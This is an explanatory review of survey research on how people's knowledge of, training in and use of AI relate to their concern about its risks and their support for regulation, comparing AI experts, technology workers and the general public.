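# How knowledge of AI relates to concern about its risks

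## Measuring what people know about AI and how much they worry

People who know artificial intelligence (AI) well often answer questions about its risks differently from people who don't. Survey researchers are trying to work out whether people worry more or less about AI as they learn about it, and how much this depends on what they learn and what they worry about. Governments and AI companies have a practical interest in the answer. If worry comes mostly from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get used to the technology, but they can't count on that if well-informed people worry just as much.

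Two recent findings seem to contradict each other. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts and ordinary Americans the same questions for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) gave people in seven countries a short factual quiz, and those who got every answer right supported regulating AI more strongly than the rest did.

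The studies measured different things, which explains most of the contradiction. McClain and colleagues identified knowledgeable people by profession and asked how they felt about AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg identified them by test score and asked about regulation. The same person could easily feel positive about AI and also favour regulating it.

### What counts as knowledge

Tested knowledge is a score on factual questions. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* tested 11,004 American adults with six multiple-choice questions in December 2022. In one, people had to choose which product uses AI from a wearable fitness tracker, a thermometer, an at-home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter. Sixty-eight percent correctly chose the tracker, but only 30% got all six questions right.

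Tests are an imperfect measure of what people know about AI. Women chose "not sure" more often than men on every one of Pew's questions, so a score partly reflects willingness to guess. The choice of facts also matters. Knowing that a fitness tracker uses AI does little to qualify someone to judge what more powerful systems might do. One of Lundgren and Tallberg's three questions asks people to identify "a feared consequence of AI" (deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos), so a high score on their test partly reflects having heard about the worries.

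Self-rated knowledge is how much people say they know, understand or have heard about AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a national survey, the question is "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" and the possible answers are "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". A weakness of this measure is that much of what a person has heard may be false. Still, in the 2022 survey, people who had heard more about AI generally did better on the quiz.

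Technical training means a computing degree, programming experience or professional work on AI. McClain and colleagues built their list of experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences, then asked each whether their work or research related in any way to AI, machine learning or similar topics.

The last measure is how much people use AI. In the 2026 survey, Pew asks people who use chatbots how often they do so, with answers ranging from almost constantly to less than several times a week. Heavy users are people who use AI tools daily or nearly so. Pew also asks how often people "interact with" AI, but the answers depend on recognition as well as use, because people can't count interactions they don't recognise. In 2022, 44% of people with a perfect quiz score said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of low scorers. Some of that gap must come from differences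 in use and some from differences in recognition, but the answers don't separate the two.

Many researchers prefer the broader term AI literacy, which means understanding what AI is, how it works and where it fails. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) note in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* that some researchers measure it with tests, others with self-ratings or practical projects, so two studies of "literacy" may have little in common. Two findings in their paper support measuring knowledge and use separately. In their own survey of 960 Americans, participants widely recognised failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that start earlier, in how developers collect and use data. Li and colleagues also cite a study of ChatGPT by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about the chatbot saw greater risks,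 while people who had used it tended to see its benefits.

### What counts as concern

The usual measure of general concern comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Because people weigh one feeling against the other, their answers depend on hope as much as fear. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 Germans rate 71 statements about AI's future on separate scales for risk, benefit and overall value. Overall value was more closely related to perceived benefit than to perceived risk. If Americans weigh risk and benefit in a similar way, a group with few "more concerned" answers may have high hopes without especially low fears.

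Asking about specific harms avoids some of this. McClain and colleagues asked how concerned people are about AI leading to job loss, for instance, and reported the share who are extremely or very concerned. Each figure still has to be reported with the harm it refers to, because the experts they surveyed worry far less than the public about job loss but at least as much about AI giving people inaccurate information.

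Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. Researchers typically ask people to estimate the chance of this from 0 to 100%. This estimate is not quite the same as worry, because someone who puts the chance at 5% can be more worried than someone who puts it at 20%.

Support for regulation is an even less direct measure of worry, because people can want a technology regulated without worrying about it. Lundgren and Tallberg used a seven-point scale to ask, "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Among their 14,239 respondents, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting it regulated was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

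Four measures of knowledge and four outcomes make sixteen possible pairings, so a claim like "informed people worry less about AI" could be true for one pairing and false for another.

### The deficit model and earlier technologies

The idea that people worry about a technology because they know little about it is older than the current debate about AI. Social scientists call this the deficit model. It holds that people who understood the science would largely share the experts' view. The model drew support in the 1980s from surveys in which Europeans and Americans did badly on textbook science questions, when scientists and governments feared that public scepticism would lead to funding cuts.

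Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested the idea on data from 193 nationally representative surveys, carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They used the raw data because journals favour positive findings, which can skew pooled published results. For each survey, they estimated how closely people's quiz scores were related to favourable attitudes to science or to a particular technology, comparing people of the same sex, age and education. Typical quiz items were true-or-false statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves" (false).

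This gave 499 estimates, which averaged 0.08. That means a person one standard deviation higher in knowledge was, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. The standard deviation measures how spread out people are, and one standard deviation is roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the top sixth. A correlation that small would, on its own, account for less than 1% of the differences in people's attitudes.

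The positive link between knowledge of science and attitudes to science is also robust. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary surveys showing no link, the average correlation only fell to 0.05. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive link in all but one of 144 countries, for both tested and self-rated knowledge.

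The average covers a lot of variation, and very little of it lies between countries. What mattered more was the subject:

| Attitude towards | Link with general science knowledge |
|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 |
| Nuclear power | about the same |
| Genetically modified food | about zero |
| Environmental science | slightly negative |

For genetically modified food, the link between knowledge and attitudes reappeared, at about 0.07, when the quiz covered biology and genetics instead of general science. This partly supports the idea that knowledge matters when it is about the topic in question, but biology knowledge also went with warmer attitudes to environmental science, which Allum and colleagues themselves found strange.

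Knowledge can affect attitudes even when the two show no overall link. Allum and colleagues cite work by Martin and Tait on agricultural biotechnology, in which well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views. Knowledge may have hardened their opinions without pushing them in one direction. In an earlier analysis, Sturgis and Allum similarly concluded that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, but interacts with other influences in a way the simple deficit model leaves out.

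None of these surveys was about AI, and it isn't obvious whether AI should resemble nuclear power or modified food. If worry follows a bell curve, the gap between the 51% of the public and the 15% of experts who are worried is about one standard deviation. At 0.08 standard deviations per step of knowledge, experts would have to be about 13 steps above the public for knowledge alone to explain the gap. That is too far to extrapolate a straight line, but if knowledge of AI relates to worry the way knowledge of science did in these surveys, something besides knowledge separates the two groups.

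### Three ways to get a correlation

Allum and colleagues rightly do not claim that knowledge causes the attitude, though it might. For example, someone could start worrying after learning that chatbots invent facts, or stop worrying after learning how a chatbot produces its sentences.

Concern about AI can also affect how much people learn about it. An illustrator who fears for her income may read everything she can find about image generators, and a teenager who loves the technology may take a computing degree. This complicates comparisons with experts, who may have been optimistic about AI before they knew much about it. Few people spend a career on something they expect to do harm, though some AI safety researchers do.

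Or neither affects the other, and a confounder, some third factor, drives both. Take an invented survey of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, in which men do better on the quiz and women worry more:

| | High scorers | of whom worried | Low scorers | of whom worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Women | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

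Men who score high on AI knowledge are as likely to worry as men who score low, and the same is true of women. The bottom row still shows a 12-point gap, with 44% of high scorers worried compared with 56% of low scorers, because men worry less than women and most of the high scorers are men.

Real surveys show the same pattern in weaker form. In Pew's 2022 quiz, 38% of men and 23% of women got everything right, and in McClain and colleagues' survey of the public, 46% of men and 55% of women felt more concerned than excited. In 2022, 31% of the perfect scorers were more concerned than excited, which implies about 41% for everyone else. Men made up roughly 62% of the perfect scorers and 45% of the others. Multiplying that difference by the nine-point gap between the sexes explains less than two of the ten points separating perfect scorers from everyone else in concern. This estimate is rough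 because it mixes figures from 2022 and 2024. The same calculation for McClain and colleagues' experts, 74% of whom are men, compared with about half of the public, explains roughly two points of the 36-point gap in concern between the two groups.

Sex is therefore a real but minor confounder. Education and income could be larger ones, because the gaps in knowledge are much bigger. 53% of Americans with a postgraduate degree got a perfect score, against 14% of those with a high school education or less, and 52% of upper-income adults did, against 15% of lower-income ones. But education and income would create a link between knowledge and concern only if they are related to concern as well. For example, Pew Research Center (2026) found that by February 2026 American men and women were equally likely to use chatbots, so sex can no longer create a link between using chatbots and worrying.

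### Reading a coefficient

With several possible confounders, splitting the sample into ever smaller tables stops working. Researchers turn to regression, which finds the equation that best predicts an outcome from several traits at once. Allum and colleagues used this one:

attitude = b0 + b1 × knowledge + b2 × sex + b3 × age + b4 × education + error

Here b0 is a starting value, and each of the other b's is a coefficient. The coefficient b1 is the predicted difference in attitude between two people who are one unit apart in knowledge and the same in sex, age and education. "Controlling for" a trait means no more than putting it in the equation, so that the comparison is between people who are alike in that respect. For the invented survey, leaving sex out and then putting it in gives two equations for the same 2,000 people:

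% worried = 56 − 12 × high score

% worried = 40 + 0 × high score + 20 × woman

Lundgren and Tallberg's coefficient of 0.257 for a perfect quiz score can't be compared directly with Allum and colleagues' 0.08 because the units differ. The 0.257 is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, while the 0.08 is in standard deviations.

A study can also control for too much. If learning about AI makes people see it as riskier, and seeing it as riskier makes them want rules, then controlling for perceived risk removes that part of knowledge's effect. Lundgren and Tallberg control for perceived risk, so their 0.257 excludes any effect knowledge has on support for regulation by changing how dangerous AI seems.

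Statistical controls only account for traits that researchers measured. They also don't establish whether learning about AI makes people worry or worry makes them learn about it. An illustrator who read up on AI because she was frightened looks the same in the data as one who became frightened after reading about it. To tell them apart, researchers have to give the information to people they choose at random.

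## Programmers and other technically trained people in the general public

Professional AI experts are rare, but a survey of a few thousand ordinary adults will include hundreds of people who have studied computing or written code. Comparing these people with the other respondents avoids some of the problems with surveying experts separately. The pollster recruits both groups the same way and asks them the same questions, and researchers can control for sex, income and education.

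### Support for developing AI in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison early on. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14, then answered, "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" Overall, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Many of the examples were helpful or harmless, such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, which may have made some respondents more favourable.

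People with computer science or programming experience were much keener than people without it, but so were graduates and people with high incomes:

| Groups compared | Share supporting AI development | Difference with controls (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing experience or none | 58% and 31% | 0.30 |
| College degree or high school at most | 57% and 29% | 0.18 |
| Income over $100,000 or under $30,000 | 59% and 33% | 0.16 |
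| Men or women | 47% and 35% | 0.17 |

The first three gaps are all close to 27 points, and they overlap, because many people with computing experience are also well-paid graduates. The last column shows what remains of each gap after controlling for the other traits in the table, along with age, race, employment, party and religion. Near the middle of a bell curve, a tenth of a standard deviation corresponds to about four percentage points, so the coefficient of 0.30 for computing experience corresponds to about 12. By this rough conversion, the controls account for more than half of the 27-point gap between people with and without computing experience. Computing experience still has the largest coefficient of the four, so it is fair for Zhang and Dafoe to describe the differences in their survey as "not easily explained away by other characteristics".

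The survey also defined "experience" broadly, so someone who took one introductory computer science course decades ago counts the same as someone who builds AI for a living. In the questionnaire, reproduced in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, people ticked any of several statements that applied to them. Of the 2,000 respondents, 501 had taken at least one college course in computer science and 222 said they had programming experience. The Center's *Appendix A* lists 735 people as having experience and 195 as having a computer science or engineering degree. Even if none of the programmers had a degree, at least 318 of the 735 must have qualified through a college course alone.

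In this crude comparison, more training doesn't seem to go with more support. Among people with degrees, 56% supported developing AI, slightly less than the 58% for everyone with experience. In the regression, a degree adds only 0.05 standard deviations to the 0.30 for experience, though with so few degree holders the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.23. Still, if understanding computers made people support AI, a whole degree should raise support noticeably more than one course. Perhaps signing up for a course mostly shows that someone already liked technology.

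### Supporting AI while worrying about it

Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether AI, robots or both "require careful management", and 82% of Americans agreed, while only 6% disagreed. About 36% of Americans had computing experience by the survey's definition, so even if everyone who disagreed came from that group, they would make up only about a sixth of it.

A more detailed question does show a difference. Zhang and Dafoe listed 13 problems, including biased hiring software, AI-assisted surveillance and autonomous weapons. Each respondent rated five of them from 0 to 3 for how important it was that governments and technology companies manage them carefully. As a group, people with computing degrees gave all 13 problems lower ratings. In a regression with the usual controls, their ratings were 0.35 points lower for hiring bias, the problem used as the baseline. The average rating for hiring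 bias was 2.54, so subtracting 0.35 still leaves computing graduates above 2, or "somewhat important".

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that this lower concern could explain why computing graduates support AI development more, but their own regressions don't fit that explanation very well. A computing degree was associated with lower ratings of how important it is to manage the problems, but with almost no additional support for AI development. Experience was associated with more support, but its coefficient for the importance of managing the problems was practically zero (−0.01). The experienced group includes 540 people without a computing degree, who seem to have been keener than average on developing AI but no less concerned about how it is managed.

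The survey also covered high-level machine intelligence, which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Among people with computing experience, 45% supported developing it, compared with 23% of people without. With the controls, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations, a little larger than for AI in general. But even the experienced group's support was 13 points lower than for AI in general.

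In the whole sample, 34% thought such machines would be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 27% thought they would be good. Expectations and support were strongly correlated (0.69), so people with computing experience probably expected better results than other people did, although a correlation across the whole sample can't establish that for one group. Slightly more people supported building the technology (31%) than expected it to do good, so at least a few supported it without expecting a good outcome.

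Technical training may also have affected when people expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median person with a computing degree put the chance of it arriving by 2068 at 73%, compared with 88% for the median person without one. Some computing graduates may have been less worried because they thought the technology was further away, rather than because they thought it was safe.

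### Familiarity and autonomous weapons

Asking about AI in general also hides differences between its uses. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) used a large academic election survey to ask 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, surgery by autonomous systems, automated cyber defence, and weapons that choose targets and fire at them without human input. Respondents rated their support for each use from 1 to 4.

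A 2020 survey of 1,000 people scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People got one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, and letting it choose music or films, and one for each correct answer to two quiz questions. The score therefore measures use of AI more than training. About 65% of people got 0 or 1, and only 46 people got 4 or 5.

People more familiar with AI were more willing to accept three of the four uses. Going from low to high familiarity raised predicted support by 9% for vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence. Familiarity was unrelated to support for the fourth use, weapons. Sex mattered more than familiarity for vehicles and surgery, where the gap between men and women was as large as the effect of four or five points on the familiarity scale.

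Horowitz and colleagues then tried each part of the score separately. Each number in this table is a difference in support on the four-point scale, and an asterisk marks estimates that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance:

| Use of AI | Uses AI at home or work | AI chooses music or films | Quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.02 |
| Surgery | 0.20* | 0.20* | 0.00 |
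| Cyber defence | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Weapons | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.14* |

Almost all of the positive relationship comes from using AI. Tested knowledge made no detectable difference to support for vehicles, surgery or cyber defence, and people who knew more were less willing to accept autonomous weapons. The weapons result deserves little weight, because with twelve estimates there is a fair chance that one will look significant by luck. The quiz was also very hard. One question asked which of four statistical methods is not a kind of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Many correct answers must have been guesses, and guessing tends to hide real relationships. Horowitz and colleagues think the questions may have been too difficult.

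The paper explains the general result for weapons by noting that few people will ever use one, so being comfortable with everyday AI doesn't carry over to them. Another possibility is that people who use a recommendation system don't mind it making mistakes about films, but would mind a weapon making mistakes about people. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Receptivity, or willingness to use AI or have it do a task, is different from lack of concern. Horowitz and colleagues expected people who already let a stranger drive them to be more willing to let a machine do it, and regular users of ride-hailing apps were more supportive of self-driving vehicles. But among people who used the apps a few times a year, 63% supported self-driving vehicles while only 24% were unconcerned about their safety.

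The "contempt" in the subtitle refers to the opposite idea, that people resist automation of tasks they are used to doing themselves. The evidence for this is thin. People without a driving licence supported self-driving vehicles slightly more than licence holders did, averaging 2.52 compared with 2.37, but only 123 people had no licence and the difference could easily be chance.

### Technology workers in 2026

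The evidence that technically trained Americans are keener on AI dates from 2018. Newer surveys that report technology workers' answers separately cover different questions, so they can't show whether this is still true, but they give some idea of how worried these workers are.

YouGov surveyed 2,177 American citizens in February and March for *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). Five percent said they worked in the technology industry and another 11% said they had in the past, about 350 people in total. Of these, 43% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

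People with technology experience were also more likely to say they were not concerned, at 51% compared with 45% of all adults. The concerned and unconcerned shares could both be higher in this group because fewer people in it were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 46% of people with technology experience were concerned, compared with 48% of all adults. The margin of error for a group of 350 is around seven points, so there is no visible difference between the two.

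The same was broadly true of misinformation, which worried 86% of people with technology experience and 84% of all adults. Those with technology experience worried somewhat less than other people about technology's effects on attention spans (64% compared with 72%) and physical health (52% compared with 59%). These figures have no statistical controls, and they cover technology of every kind, so somebody worried about human extinction could have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The technology industry also employs salespeople and accountants, and many programmers work outside it, for banks or hospitals.

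Technology workers seem more worried than other workers about AI's effect on their jobs. In a May 2026 poll with the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 37% of technology workers felt AI made their job less secure, the highest share of any industry, compared with 19% of workers overall and 9% in construction and skilled trades.

### What technical training stands in for

In 2026, 20% of men and 12% of women had worked in the technology industry at some point, according to YouGov. The figure was 22% for people with family incomes above $100,000 and 13% for those below $50,000. Sex and income could therefore confound any comparison of technology workers with everyone else.

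Zhang and Dafoe controlled for sex about as well as any survey could. They controlled less well for income, because they grouped it into four broad bands and 303 of their 2,000 respondents declined to report it. Horowitz and colleagues controlled for sex, age and education but not income, so some of the effect they attribute to familiarity could be due to income.

How much income matters depends on the question. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a report on a 2026 survey of workers by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that income, age, industry and party did little to predict workers' views on AI, while their existing beliefs predicted much more. If that is right, income differences between technology workers and others can't explain much about who worries about jobs today, though higher incomes were clearly associated with support for AI development in 2018.

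Neither study controlled for whether people already liked technology, or for what they stood to gain or lose at work. Zhang and Dafoe included whether people had a job, but not what the job was. They suspected that the type of job mattered, because the groups least enthusiastic about AI (women, people with little education and people on low incomes) tended to have the jobs most at risk of automation.

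In 2018, programmers could expect AI to automate other people's work and create demand for their own. By 2026, AI was writing much of the code at leading AI companies, and technology workers felt less secure than any other group in the SurveyMonkey poll. If programmers' extra support for AI in 2018 came from their career prospects, it should have shrunk by now, and perhaps reversed, whereas support that came from understanding the technology or simply liking it should have survived. Asking programmers the 2018 question again would help distinguish between these explanations.

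## AI experts and the public answering the same questions

Unlike most technology workers and computing graduates, the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed work on AI. They had all presented or published work at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The experts and the general public gave very different answers to some of the questions both groups were asked, and almost the same answers to others.

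### How Pew found its experts

There is no register of AI experts, so who could count as one depended on the choice of conferences. The conferences included NeurIPS and AAAI, where researchers present technical papers, as well as one on fairness and accountability, one on government policy and law, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York.

The search found 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States. Few of them replied to the first invitations in August 2024, so the researchers waited for the academic year to begin and offered a $25 gift card. By the end of October, 1,013 people had completed the survey, about 12% of the list.

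The public sample consists of 5,410 adults from Pew's standing panel, who answered in August 2024. Most people Pew invites never join the panel or later drop out, so the overall response rate is only 3%, lower than for the experts. But Pew can correct the public sample by weighting it. For example, if young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting requires knowing the makeup of the whole population. The census provides this for American adults, but no one has such figures for AI experts, so Pew left the experts' answers unweighted. Those answers describe the 1,013 people who replied, who may or may not resemble AI experts in general.

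Those 1,013 people were younger and more academic than the word "expert" suggests. Forty percent were still students, and about two-thirds had spent less than ten years working on or studying AI. Universities employed 66% of them and private companies 21%. The typical respondent was probably more like a doctoral student with a conference paper than a senior engineer at a company like OpenAI.

### Where the groups differ and where they agree

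The table runs from the largest gap to the smallest. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Share who | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Feel more concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Are highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
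| Are highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Think AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Are highly concerned about AI impersonating people | 78% | 65% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
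| Worry more that regulation will be too lax than too strict | 58% | 56% |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts appear much less worried on the general question about concern and excitement than on questions about specific risks. McClain and colleagues asked about seven worries: the five in the table, misuse of personal data, and people not understanding what AI can do. On average, 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned about each, a gap of 11 points, compared with 36 on the general question. Without job loss and human connection, the average gap is about five points. Much of the 36-point gap therefore seems to come from the experts' higher hopes, because people answering the general question weigh their hopes against their fears.

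The experts sometimes expect more disruption than the public does. Fewer of them think AI will reduce the total number of jobs over the next 20 years (39%, against 64% of the public), but more of them expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62%, against 33%). The groups probably differ on truck drivers because they disagree about driverless vehicles. 51% of the experts thought AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public. Here, knowing more about the technology, or at least having more confidence in it, goes with expecting more job losses.

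### Why optimists can want stricter rules

Among the experts, 56% expect AI to be good for the country and 56% worry that the government will regulate it too little. Because these shares add up to 112%, at least 12% of the experts must hold both views. If the views were unrelated, about 31% would hold both.

An expert can consistently be optimistic about AI and still want rules on it. Suppose she gives AI an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm. She expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 units of good, so she is an optimist. Now suppose a rule would halve the chance of harm, raising the chance of good to 90%, but would also reduce the good outcome from 10 units to 9. With the rule she expects 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.1 units, so she should want it. Her optimism gives her a reason to care how much good a rule would prevent, but she still has a reason to want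 one.

Of the experts, 20% thought major harm to humans from AI was very or extremely likely within 20 years, and another 30% thought it was somewhat likely. Most of the experts also doubt that companies will act responsibly unless they are made to.

The wording of the question matters too. Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would "go too far" or "not go far enough" in regulating AI. In 2024 the United States had no general federal law on AI, so even someone who wanted light rules could worry about getting too few. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert at a nonprofit who wanted "limited regulations" so that the country could compete, but thought having no guardrails at all was "wild".

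Similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) were more worried about too little regulation of AI than too much. But more of the experts worried about too much (28%, against 21% of the public), and more of the public were unsure. Among people who took a side, the gap was a little wider, with 73% of the public and 67% of the experts more worried about too little. About 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

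### How much the experts' sex, race and age explain

Judged by how men and women in the general public answer, the experts' surplus of men explained little of the gap in concern. But the sexes differ more among experts, so their own answers are a better test. One can reweight the experts, which means recalculating their answers as if the group had a different make-up. For feeling more concerned than excited, an expert group of half men and half women would give 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 24 = 17.5%. The same calculation works for the other questions:

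| Share who | Male experts | Female experts | All experts | Half men, half women | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 15% | 17.5% | 51% |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 47% | 41.5% | 11% |
| Expect a positive effect on the country | 63% | 36% | 56% | 49.5% | 17% |
| Expect to benefit personally | 81% | 64% | 76% | 72.5% | 24% |

Balancing the sexes narrows the gap between experts and the public by 2.5 of 36 points on concern and by 6.5 of 39 points on AI's effect on the country. Even if all the experts were women, they would still be far more positive than the public. Female experts were twice as likely as men in the general public to feel more excited than concerned (30% versus 15%).

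Race could matter more, because half of the experts were Asian and Asian Americans are much less worried about AI than other Americans. In the public survey, 28% of Asian adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 54% of white adults. Pew had too few Black and Hispanic experts to report the experts' answers by race, so the experts can't be reweighted to match the public. Reweighting the public to match the experts' racial mix lowers its share of "more concerned" answers from 51% to about 39%, a drop equal to a third of the gap between the two groups. Matching the experts' age profile alone lowers the public's share to about 45%, and matching their balance of men and women alone lowers it to 48%.

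Adding up all three reductions would bring the public down to about 30%, still twice the experts' 15%. That sum probably overstates what these traits explain, because Asian Americans are younger than average, so it counts some of the difference twice. The race figure is also hard to interpret because Pew's Asian respondents all spoke English and many may have technical degrees or jobs, so race may partly reflect knowledge of AI. The published tables also don't break down the public's answers by education, though 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree.

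Race accounts for less of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. If the public had the same racial mix as the experts, the share expecting AI to be good for the country would rise only from 17% to about 24%, compared with 56% of experts.

### Universities and companies

Experts at private companies were slightly more positive about AI than those at universities. More of them felt more excited than concerned (54% vs. 45%), and more expected AI to have a good effect on the country (63% vs. 55%). Fewer felt more concerned than excited (12% vs. 15%), but that difference could be due to chance. If working in AI makes people speak well of it, the effect should be strongest among those whose employers sell it. But university experts, who have no AI products to sell, were still 36 percentage points less likely than the public to be more concerned than excited.

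Academic experts know far more about AI than the average American, but they trust the companies building it no more. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts who worked for companies. Company experts may be more confident because they know more about how carefully companies develop AI, because they are reluctant to think badly of their employers, or because they already trusted them when they took the job.

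A university post doesn't rule out a personal stake in AI either. Academic researchers depend on grants and on demand for their skills, and many of the students will look for jobs in industry. Comparing respondents by employer can test whether company interests affect their answers, but not whether the stake that everyone in the field has in its success does.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

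In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether experts see different risks and benefits in AI than the public does, or see the same ones but care about them differently. Pew's questions can't establish this. The researchers gave academic AI researchers the same 71 statements that 1,100 Germans had rated in their earlier survey. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on four scales: how likely the development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall, which the study calls value.

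The researchers emailed about 450 academics from their own networks and from lists of conference authors, and got usable answers from 119. Almost three-quarters of these worked in Germany or the Netherlands, and 93 were men. Only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while the other 62 said they were well-informed or had basic knowledge.

| Average rating, from −100 to 100 | Public | Experts |
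|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13 | 25 |
| Personal risk | 35 | 19 |
| Benefit | −5 | 15 |
| Value | −20 | −4 |

People answered on six-point scales, so one step equals 40 points here, and the largest gap between the groups, in benefit, is about half a step. The absolute levels don't mean much, because they depend on how many gloomy statements are on the list. The two groups also largely agreed on which developments would be good and which bad, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings across the 71 statements.

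The experts and the public disagreed more about what is likely to happen. The public thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI (18, against −24 for the experts) and that AI would lead to loneliness (26, against −22). Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, but the experts were much surer (−76, against −20 for the public). A researcher who gives extinction a small but real chance could still have picked "will not happen" on this scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked AI researchers for probabilities instead.

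Experts were more worried than the public about other harms. They thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people (67 for experts, 13 for the public) and that criminals would misuse it (91 and 68), and they rated both more negatively. They also felt more negative about AI monitoring people's behaviour in public (−51 and −22). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so small differences are unreliable, but these results mostly fit Pew's finding that experts worry at least as much as the public about bias and inaccurate information.

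### Different weights or different ratings

Brauner and colleagues used regression to find out how people weigh risk against benefit. They predicted value from risk and benefit, treated the coefficients as the weights, and ran the analysis in two ways.

In their main analysis, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's 15 ratings and compared people with one another. If one member of the public saw 10 points more risk in AI than another but the same benefit, the equation predicts a value rating 3.6 points lower. For experts, the difference was only 2.0 points. The two groups were more alike on benefit, where seeing 10 points more benefit but the same risk predicts a value rating 7.0 points higher for the public and 6.2 points higher for experts. The researchers conclude that experts discount risk more than the public does, perhaps because experts are used to the technology.

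In an appendix, they averaged each statement's ratings and compared statements with one another. This is the more natural analysis for asking why a group likes one use of AI and dislikes another, and it gives these equations:

Public: value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

Experts: value = −7.0 − 0.483 × risk + 0.795 × benefit

Thinking a particular use of AI is risky lowers experts' opinion of it about as much as it lowers the public's.

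"AI decides on medical treatments" is a good example, because the groups disagreed about it strongly. The public gave it 46 for risk and 6 for benefit, and the experts gave it 13 and 55. With the public's ratings and weights, the predicted value is 1.4 − 0.504 × 45.9 + 0.710 × 5.8 = −18, close to the −15 that the public actually gave. With the experts' ratings and weights it is 31, and their actual rating was 39. Swapping the weights shows which of the two matters:

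| Predicted value | Public's weights | Experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public's ratings of risk and benefit | −18 | −25 |
| Experts' ratings of risk and benefit | 34 | 31 |

The public's predicted view of AI choosing treatments becomes slightly more negative if it weighs danger and usefulness as the experts do. Keeping the public's own weights but using the experts' ratings of danger and usefulness raises the predicted value by 52 points. The two groups therefore disagree about how dangerous and how useful the system would be, but hardly at all about how to weigh danger against usefulness.

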